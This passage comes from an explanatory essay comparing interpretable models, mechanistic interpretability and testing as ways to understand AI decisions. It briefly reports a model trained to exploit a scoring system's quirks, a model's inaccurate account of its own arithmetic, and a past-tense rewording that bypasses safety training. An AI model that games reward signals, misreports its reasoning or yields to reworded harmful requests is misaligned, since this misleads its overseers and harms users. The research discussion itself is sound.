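COMPAS is also a poor example of a complex model. Rudin herself notes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could probably read it if the company published it. Better evidence comes from comparing CORELS with eight other learning algorithms on the same data. The eight included random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and there were no statistically significant differences in accuracy among the nine algorithms.

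However, most of these competing methods ran with their default settings. Rudin complains that researchers exaggerate the advantage of complex models by tuning the alternatives badly, and a sceptic could similarly complain that this comparison exaggerates the advantage of the simple model.

For the comparison, Angelino and colleagues also reduced COMPAS's scores, which run from 1 to 10, to a yes or no by counting 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. A court may want to distinguish a 5 from a 10, which the rule list cannot do. Scorecards are better for this. Rudin describes a five-line scorecard that a program called RiskSLIM learned from data. The scorecard adds or subtracts a point for facts such as age and prior arrests, and each total corresponds to a risk of arrest within three years, from 11.9% for the lowest score to 95.3% for the highest.

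Short lists leave fewer chances for data-entry errors, an advantage that may not show up in accuracy figures. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail decisions.

Like COMPAS, the rules wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black people than for white people. None of the best lists used race, even when Angelino and colleagues made it available. The researchers suggest that the disparity arises because black people in these records tended to be younger and had more earlier crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white people. Anyone who reads the third rule can see how this would happen and can argue about whether a court should count earlier crimes this way. With COMPAS, people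 outside the company can measure the disparity but cannot trace it to a rule.

### What a readable model can expose

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case in which a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern. In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned a set of rules, including one that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

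The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

A neural network was the most accurate model in that project. The researchers decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable additive model on the same records. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. The asthma pattern appeared again, but doctors could see it in the model and engineers could correct it without retraining the whole model.

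Post-hoc explanations can also catch such problems. LIME, for example, helped students notice the snow behind the wolves. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient. She says that an interpretable model would have revealed this, but that even a post-hoc explanation would have.

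The additive model's curves show everything it does with asthma, while a post-hoc list shows only what the method found. Even so, somebody has to recognise the problem. This rule looked wrong immediately because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. A mistaken pattern in a less familiar feature could be just as visible and still go unnoticed.

### Why a simple model might exist

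Rudin gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Any set of records is finite, so many different models usually fit it about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler one could closely imitate. The simpler model would be nearly as accurate, so it would belong to the set too.

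The argument is about what is likely, and Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs support. It seems most convincing where the data are noisy. In the Florida records, people with identical features had different outcomes, which limits the accuracy of every model and leaves room for many equally good ones. The argument is less convincing where the input nearly determines the answer but finding it takes a complicated calculation, such as identifying an animal in a photograph.

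Since 2022, researchers have been able to list the near-best models of one simple kind, small decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through them ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. The programs give each tree a cost, which is its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. They then collect every tree T that satisfies

C(T) ≤ (1 + ε) C(T*)

where C is the cost, T* is the best tree and ε is a tolerance. If the best tree costs 0.400 and the tolerance is 3%, every tree that costs up to 0.412 is in the set.

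Such sets can be enormous. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) notes that ten features and four levels of questions can give more than a trillion trees. The paper's program, SORTD, produces the trees from best to worst, so a user who stops early still has the best ones.

To do this, SORTD keeps a ranked list of subtrees for each side of a question. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. The lowest combined score is 0.20. The next lowest must come from replacing one of the two subtrees with the second best on its side. Replacing the right one gives 0.42, and replacing the left one gives 0.50. The program outputs the tree that scores 0.42 and saves the other for later.

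*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes PRAXIS, a program that gives up some completeness for speed. Before exploring a question, PRAXIS quickly estimates the loss from finishing the tree on each side. If the two estimates together exceed the limit, it skips that question. The estimates can be too high, so PRAXIS can miss trees that belong in the set. On the data sets where the complete set was available for comparison, it found more than 98% of the trees on average.

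Heile and colleagues, who include Rudin, timed PRAXIS against SORTD and TreeFARMS, the program from 2022. These are three of their results for trees with up to five levels of questions:

| Data set | Records | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 12.5 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
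| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |

Arslan and colleagues found SORTD up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS, but it was much slower on the taxi data. PRAXIS was the fastest in all three cases, and it makes this kind of search practical for everyday work.

These programs compare each tree with the best small tree, so they do not show that a simple model can match a black box. Rudin compares simple models with the most accurate model of any kind. If the best small tree were ten points less accurate than a neural network, the programs would still return millions of trees, all roughly ten points worse than the network. Testing her argument requires training a strong black box as well and comparing its accuracy with that of the trees.

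The programs do offer a choice among accurate trees. Arslan and colleagues searched the ten million most accurate trees for ones that treated two groups more equally. A hospital could similarly look for a tree that avoids an expensive test or makes sense to its doctors. Rudin considers this freedom a strength because experts can add their own requirements without losing much accuracy.

The same freedom can look arbitrary to the people a model judges. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it produced a list that predicted a new charge for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS. The original list would predict a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, while this one would predict no new charge.

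Each list would show him exactly how it produced its own prediction, but not why the court should use that list instead of the other. Critics of post-hoc lists complain that somebody has to choose among several possible explanations. Readable models require a similar choice among several possible models, and that choice can change the decision itself.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is mainly about structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments). She criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US military research agency, in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. The diagram was not based on any data, and its axes had no units.

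Rudin's evidence includes a 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models did just as well on these data, and one of them, an additive model by her own group, won a prize.

A larger and more recent test gives her less support. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark that compares methods for predicting from tables. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. They then ran 16 types of model on these, with 200 randomly chosen settings for most types.

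Boosted trees, which add up a long series of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, remained competitive. The best neural networks equalled or beat them when Erickson and colleagues tuned each network and combined several versions of it. On small data sets, the best were foundation models, large networks already trained on many other tables. Combinations of different types of model did best of all, but a person could not read any of these as a list of rules.

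The explainable boosting machine is the most readable of the advanced methods in TabArena, but Erickson and colleagues do not name it among the leaders. It learns a curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, and is a modern relative of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

An explainable boosting machine is not a short list either, since with 100 features it can have 100 curves, plus terms for pairs of features. Someone could study each curve, but few people could hold them all in mind. TabArena did not include rule lists or scorecards, so it doesn't directly measure how much predictive performance a really short model loses. The loss is probably larger than the explainable boosting machine's on many of the data sets, because a handful of rules can express much less than 100 curves.

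TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. It treats each data set as a series of matches, in which the model with the better score wins. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of its matches, rising to 76% with a lead of 200 points and 91% with a lead of 400. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition.

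Elo measures how often one model beats another, but not by how much. A model that was 0.1 points more accurate on every data set would win every match and finish with a far higher rating, although a bank might never notice the difference. A low rating for readable models would therefore show that they usually lose, but the difference could be too small to matter. To judge that, a lender or hospital would need to compare the models' errors on its own records.

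Rudin also argues that benchmarks like this give every method the same fixed data, whereas engineers on real projects study the results, find problems in the data and try again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where some of the cable records dated from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

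This is a good reason to build a readable model during a project, but it does not show that the final model should be readable. A team could use the readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the cleaned data. Rudin's experience suggests that the black box would then gain very little, at least in the fields where she has worked. She wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

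The argument is much harder to make for images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a rule about a few pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains with this kind of data, and proposes building some interpretability into them. She and her colleagues designed a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those in training photographs of that species. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks they built it from.

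These comparisons determine the network's answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But the network uses many ordinary layers to compute how similar two patches are. A person can see that it matched one throat to another without knowing which aspects of the throats made them score as similar.

For open-ended text, nobody has produced a list of rules or other readable model, whether by hand or from data, that can answer arbitrary questions, summarise a contract and fix a computer program as well as a language model can. Developers can give a language model readable rules to follow, but the network that applies them remains a black box.

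Rudin suggests two policies that would make organisations measure the trade-off between accuracy and readability. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder policy fits the evidence better, since using a readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy on the Florida records but may sacrifice considerably more elsewhere. It would also help counter the commercial incentive to sell black boxes, which exists because a company can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

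### When readable rules explain badly

Even an accurate list of rules can be a poor explanation. Siala and colleagues (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found that widely used programs for learning rules produce overlaps and redundancies. Rules overlap when more than one applies to the same case, sometimes with opposite predictions. A rule or condition is redundant if removing it changes no prediction.

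Rules in the recidivism list can overlap. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences fits the first rule, so the reason given for his prediction is that he is young and male. He also fits the third rule, because he has more than three priors. If he were 24, the first rule would no longer apply, but the prediction would stay the same. The reason given accurately describes how the list reached its prediction, but it is misleading about what would change that prediction.

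The order of the rules can also hide conditions. Angelino and colleagues used CORELS on New York police records to predict whether officers who stopped and searched someone would find a weapon. One of the lists checks these rules in order: it predicts a weapon if the officer's reason for the stop was a suspicious object, a weapon if the stop was on public transport, no weapon if it was in public housing, and a weapon if it was in Manhattan. The Manhattan rule applies only if the first three don't, so "the stop was in Manhattan" is an incomplete reason for its prediction. The further down a list a rule is, the more unstated conditions it can have.

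Rudin suggests that a lender using a model with hundreds of rules could still give short explanations, because it would only need to show each applicant one rule that led to the refusal. Her example includes a rule for refusing anyone with a short credit history and at least one bad past trade (a credit account that went wrong), and another for refusing anyone with at least four bad trades. An applicant with a short history and five bad trades fits both. If the lender shows only the first rule, the applicant may wait years for a longer history and then be refused under the second. The lender could prevent this by showing every rule that applies, but the explanation would be longer.

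## The view that an explanation must trace the internal mechanism

Nobody has a list of rules that can do what a language model does, so Rudin's remedy of using an interpretable model instead of an opaque one is not yet available for these systems. A list fitted to a model's inputs and outputs can also misdescribe how the model works, even if it predicts every output correctly. Suppose a program adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 10,000 sums. The explanation "It adds the ones, carries and adds the tens" would predict every answer correctly, but it would be false because the program does not carry out those steps.

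Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe a network's internal computations in terms people can understand. They conclude that an explanation must be based on those computations. They can accept a short explanation if each step corresponds to a part of the network and if changing that part changes the output as the explanation predicts.

### How circuit tracing works

In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, published a detailed method for tracing a model's internal mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

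A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. The numbers the neurons produce for a particular text, called activations, are hard to interpret directly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

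The first step is therefore to replace the neurons with something more readable. Building on earlier work by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, the researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of each block of neurons using a much larger set of units. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active units)

where y is the real output of a block, ŷ is the transcoder's imitation, and the sum runs over the layers. The number λ sets the price of activity. Because of this price, only about 235 of the 30 million units in the largest Haiku transcoder are active at a typical token. Many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. Researchers call these units features, but they are inside the model, unlike the features of a loan application, so "internal features" is a clearer name. People label each one by reading the texts that activate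 it most strongly.

The second step traces the links between internal features for a single prompt. The researchers hold attention fixed at the pattern it had on that prompt, which reduces the direct influence of one internal feature on another to a multiplication:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight of the link from s to t)

Researchers can then work backwards from the output to whatever contributed to it, producing a diagram called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of internal features in the graph to a tenth and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

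The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model might have relied on a memorised association. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered the unchanged Dallas prompt with "Sacramento".

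An outside test could not have established that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt would also produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model did so.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition example is the clearest case of a plausible explanation that does not match the mechanism. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, the graph shows several paths operating in parallel. Some paths approximate the sum, with internal features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits, and in it a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, and no step carries a 1.

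Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing parts of the last-digit path. When they suppressed the internal features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, with the tens digit unchanged and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12. The model instead answered 91, and the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

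Better evidence that the last-digit path is real comes from text that does not look like arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active when Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

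They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer was that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens, but the graph for this conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to describe addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. They found similar mismatches in some longer written reasoning.

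The carrying explanation is short and clear, gives the right answer to every sum, and would satisfy somebody who only wanted to check that 95 is correct. But it would mislead somebody who wanted to predict the model's mistakes, because Haiku has no carrying step. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, while Haiku's errors probably have other causes, such as a poor estimate of the sum's size.

### How much the tracing leaves out

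Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas and addition examples from their successes. They say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

One reason is that the transcoder is an imperfect copy. Its average reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. The graph includes what the transcoder misses as error terms, which influence other parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program that searches for passwords. The graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

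Ameisen and colleagues also ran a smaller, 18-layer language model with its neurons completely replaced by a transcoder. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt. This correction guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

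The replacement model is therefore also a surrogate, and like any surrogate it can have high fidelity but poor faithfulness. On a prompt about capital cities, one type of transcoder showed internal features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers. The type the researchers prefer reduced this to a much shorter path, which is easier to read but may not be what the model does. When they made the same change in the original model and the replacement, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged considerably over further layers.

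Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to an internal feature that responds to text following "(B)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happens in the attention, which the method does not explain.

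The labour involved is also a practical limit. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. A bank that wanted to explain thousands of decisions a day would need to automate most of this work. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for tracing openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

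These gaps are a bigger obstacle to proving that a model has no problem than to finding one. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to cater to the quirks of an automated scoring system, including a bias toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Internal features for the scoring system's quirks were active in every conversation, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who found such features would have learned something important. But Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing with their method would be only very weak evidence that a model was safe, because they could easily have missed the relevant computation.

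### Whether the labels are another short list

After the pruning and grouping, most people see a diagram with a few boxes marked "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The diagram is itself a list of criteria, and it depends on the labels being right. Lindsey and colleagues call the labels "very rough interpretations". For example, one of their Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" omits that detail, which doesn't matter in the Dallas example but might in another prompt.

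Addition allows an unusually strict test of the labels researchers give to internal features, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when a feature is active. For most subjects, they can only read examples and guess. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two approaches and found many mistakes in their guesses. In one case, they had thought that a feature for adding 6 and 9 was active for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in the examples.

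A label can have a high overall score even if it is usually wrong when it predicts activity. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If the internal feature responds to exactly those 200, the label "sums ending in 5" wrongly predicts activity for the other 800. It is still right for 92% of all the sums, because it correctly predicts no activity for the 9,000 that don't end in 5.

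Changing the feature and watching the output might not expose the mistake either. In 36 + 59, suppressing the feature should disturb the last digit under either label. Telling the labels apart would require a sum such as 42 + 53, whose answer ends in 5 although neither number ends in 6 or 9. Likewise, the Dallas experiment supports the label "Texas" for the Dallas prompt but does not establish everything that activates those features.

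Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be less reliable on vaguer subjects, such as refusing a request, which involves many slightly different internal features. They generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, which makes it harder to save labour by automating the labelling. Sometimes no single feature fits the label people want. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. "Say 'during'" could still be a useful name for a group of features, but someone has to decide which features belong to it.

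### Networks trained to be traceable

Rudin advised restricting a model's form before training it, and some researchers now do something similar with language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train networks in which most of the weights must be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so these networks have far fewer paths to follow.

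To compare these networks with ordinary ones, they looked for the smallest part of each network that could still perform a simple task. In the sparse networks, this part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. They then removed only this part, and performance on the task fell severely. The second test is important because a network might contain a small part that *could* do a task but mainly use another part to do it.

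*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary network used for comparison. But a list of explained weights can be very long, and one weight can play different parts in different computations. Some critics, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025), doubt that complex systems can be compressed into a readable mechanism.

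Researchers have so far used sparse networks to study simple behaviours, and the 2026 paper says only that these networks retain "some" ability to model language. They do not explain the models that people already use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse network together with "bridges", which are simple conversions between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. They want a computation to pass from one network to the other and still predict text well. The sparse network is then a more readable counterpart of the ordinary model, but researchers would still have to check that both perform a task in the same way.

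### A list of words read from inside the model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a method that produces a short list directly from a model's activations, without anyone labelling internal features. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer. J measures how a small change in the first tends to affect the second, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying the activations at layer ℓ by J, and then converting the result into token scores as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranking of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The top few are words that these activations generally dispose the model to produce. The method is called the Jacobian lens.

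For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new word in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

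The lens can also show steps in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lists from successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5 put 21 first, then 42, then 49. A person would probably write down the same steps, so a model's arithmetic may sometimes resemble human arithmetic, despite the mismatch over carrying.

These results give some support to short lists. The patterns that researchers can name using the lens never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they seem to have a large effect on multi-step reasoning. The researchers used a different method to build patterns for the unstated steps, then split each into a part they could name using the lens and the rest. Swapping the nameable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading to the nameable part.

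The same paper shows that the list is not a complete explanation, because a word can be on it without influencing a given output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

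An auditor who reads only the list can also miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break them in about the right place, which requires some record of how long each line is. No numbers appeared on the list while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained.

Anthropic published comments by outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that the addition example may reflect the same division between what a model computes automatically and what it can report, but they say this is not yet well documented. They point out that people also invent explanations for processes they cannot observe in themselves.

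Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He expects the lens to help suggest what an auditor should investigate, but also to produce many false positives and miss some important things. Its basic version can only identify concepts that fit into a single token, and Nanda thinks a model's concepts are highly unlikely to correspond one-to-one with its tokens.

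## The view that testing can replace explanation

Tracing how a model produces one short answer can take hours, and the result usually leaves out most of the mechanism. Some researchers and philosophers conclude that the effort would be better spent measuring how well a system works. People can count a model's wrong decisions without knowing how it reached them.

An engineer can measure reliability by comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes on records left out of its training. An auditor can measure fairness by comparing error rates across groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS without access to its formula. A tester can measure safety by giving a chatbot thousands of dangerous requests and counting how often it helps.

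These tests also have a known margin of error, which explanations seldom do. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, its chance of passing all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the 3,000 cases are a random sample of the cases that will arise in use, and much of the dispute over testing is about that assumption.

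### The argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on evidence of this kind. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that the drug helped.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes. Doctors often know so few of them that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large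 doses of beta-carotene had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

He concludes that a hospital may be putting patients at risk needlessly if it picks a less accurate model because people can understand it, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Preferring the doctor's own judgement carries the same risk. London notes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods.

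London recommends something much stricter than a single accuracy test. Regulators would approve a system only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on several data sets, look for circumstances in which it fails, and compare it with existing care in trials. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for a model tested only on past records. A randomised trial shows that a drug caused patients to improve, while a test on old records shows only that predictions matched outcomes. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia would have passed such a test, since it was true of the records. London replies that the rule was accurate about patients who receive normal care, and that the mistake would have been using it to decide who needs care. That seems right, but doctors spotted the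 danger by reading the rule, whereas a trial would have had to send asthmatic patients home to find it.

Hospitals may also skip the later checks. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring them after release.

### Whether explanation is only a means

Maya Krishnan argued more generally in 2020 that people mostly want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness or trustworthiness, and that there may be other ways to achieve these (summarised in Pedeferri, 2021, *Against Interpretability*). For instance, a lender worried about discrimination could compare how often it wrongly refuses people from different groups.

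Krishnan also thinks the demand for an "understandable" system is unclear, because it could refer to the prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Knowing the process does not supply the justification. She compares a description of the process to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. If she is right, even a perfect trace of how a system refused a loan would not show whether the bank should have refused it. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

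*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) describes how current explanation methods can fail when a doctor has to decide about one patient. One common method is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven heat-map methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays. The maps did worse than human experts at locating the signs of disease. Even a map that highlights the right part of a lung does not show what the model detected there.

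Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend rigorous validation on data like those used to build the model and on data from elsewhere. They caution against making explanation a condition for using a model in a clinic. They object to the explanations available at the time, so a better method could answer their objection but not Krishnan's.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim had already given a reason to doubt that tests can serve every purpose directly. They agree that many systems need no explanation, such as those that sort post by postal code. People need an explanation when they cannot fully state what they want from a system. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can measure. A lender may want a "fair" model without being able to reduce fairness to a formula, or may protect certain groups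 and miss a bias that nobody had considered. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, picked up gender biases from text, and people noticed only afterwards.

Once people have noticed a bias, they can test for it. So Krishnan's argument works best for goals and dangers that somebody has already identified, and explanations may be most useful for finding the others.

### Whether a large model can have a short explanation

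Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could produce a short account of a large model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule.

Their main argument is that an advanced model can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Its weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, that would suggest the model didn't need to be so large. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous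 ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the research has a poor record. One study found that some heat maps barely changed when researchers set parts of the network to random values. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to perform one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Potts, who works in the field, is more positive about it and writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that its success stories are increasing fast.

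A model's file size is a poor predictor of how long an explanation must be. The program that looks up sums in a table of 10,000 answers could be large, but "it adds two numbers" describes everything it outputs. Researchers also rarely try to explain a whole model at once; the graph of the Dallas prompt, for example, explains one answer.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it counts against testing as well, because a set of tests is also a tiny sample of what a model might do and can miss rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not propose relying on tests alone. They favour representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons rather than tracing individual parts.

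A forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, comes closer to arguing for testing. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment. But before release, testers usually have only an imitation of the environment where the agent will be used.

### Cases the tests leave out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. In one medical study it cites, models that had done well in tests still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Researchers have also bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, so a model that refuses every request on a tester's list may comply when the same requests are reworded.

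The form of a test also affects its result. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats. The margin of error from 3,000 multiple-choice questions does not cover that difference, because it accounts only for chance in which questions were selected.

A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut, such as the word "portable" on chest X-rays. Suppose a hospital uses portable machines for 80% of patients with pneumonia, who are often too ill to move, and for 10% of patients without it. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever the word appears, regardless of how the lungs look, would correctly classify 80% of the first group and 90% of the second. If half the patients have pneumonia, its accuracy is 85%, and testing it on more patients from the same hospital would give about the same figure.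 At a hospital with the same proportion of pneumonia patients that used portable machines for everyone, the model would predict pneumonia every time, and its accuracy would be 50%.

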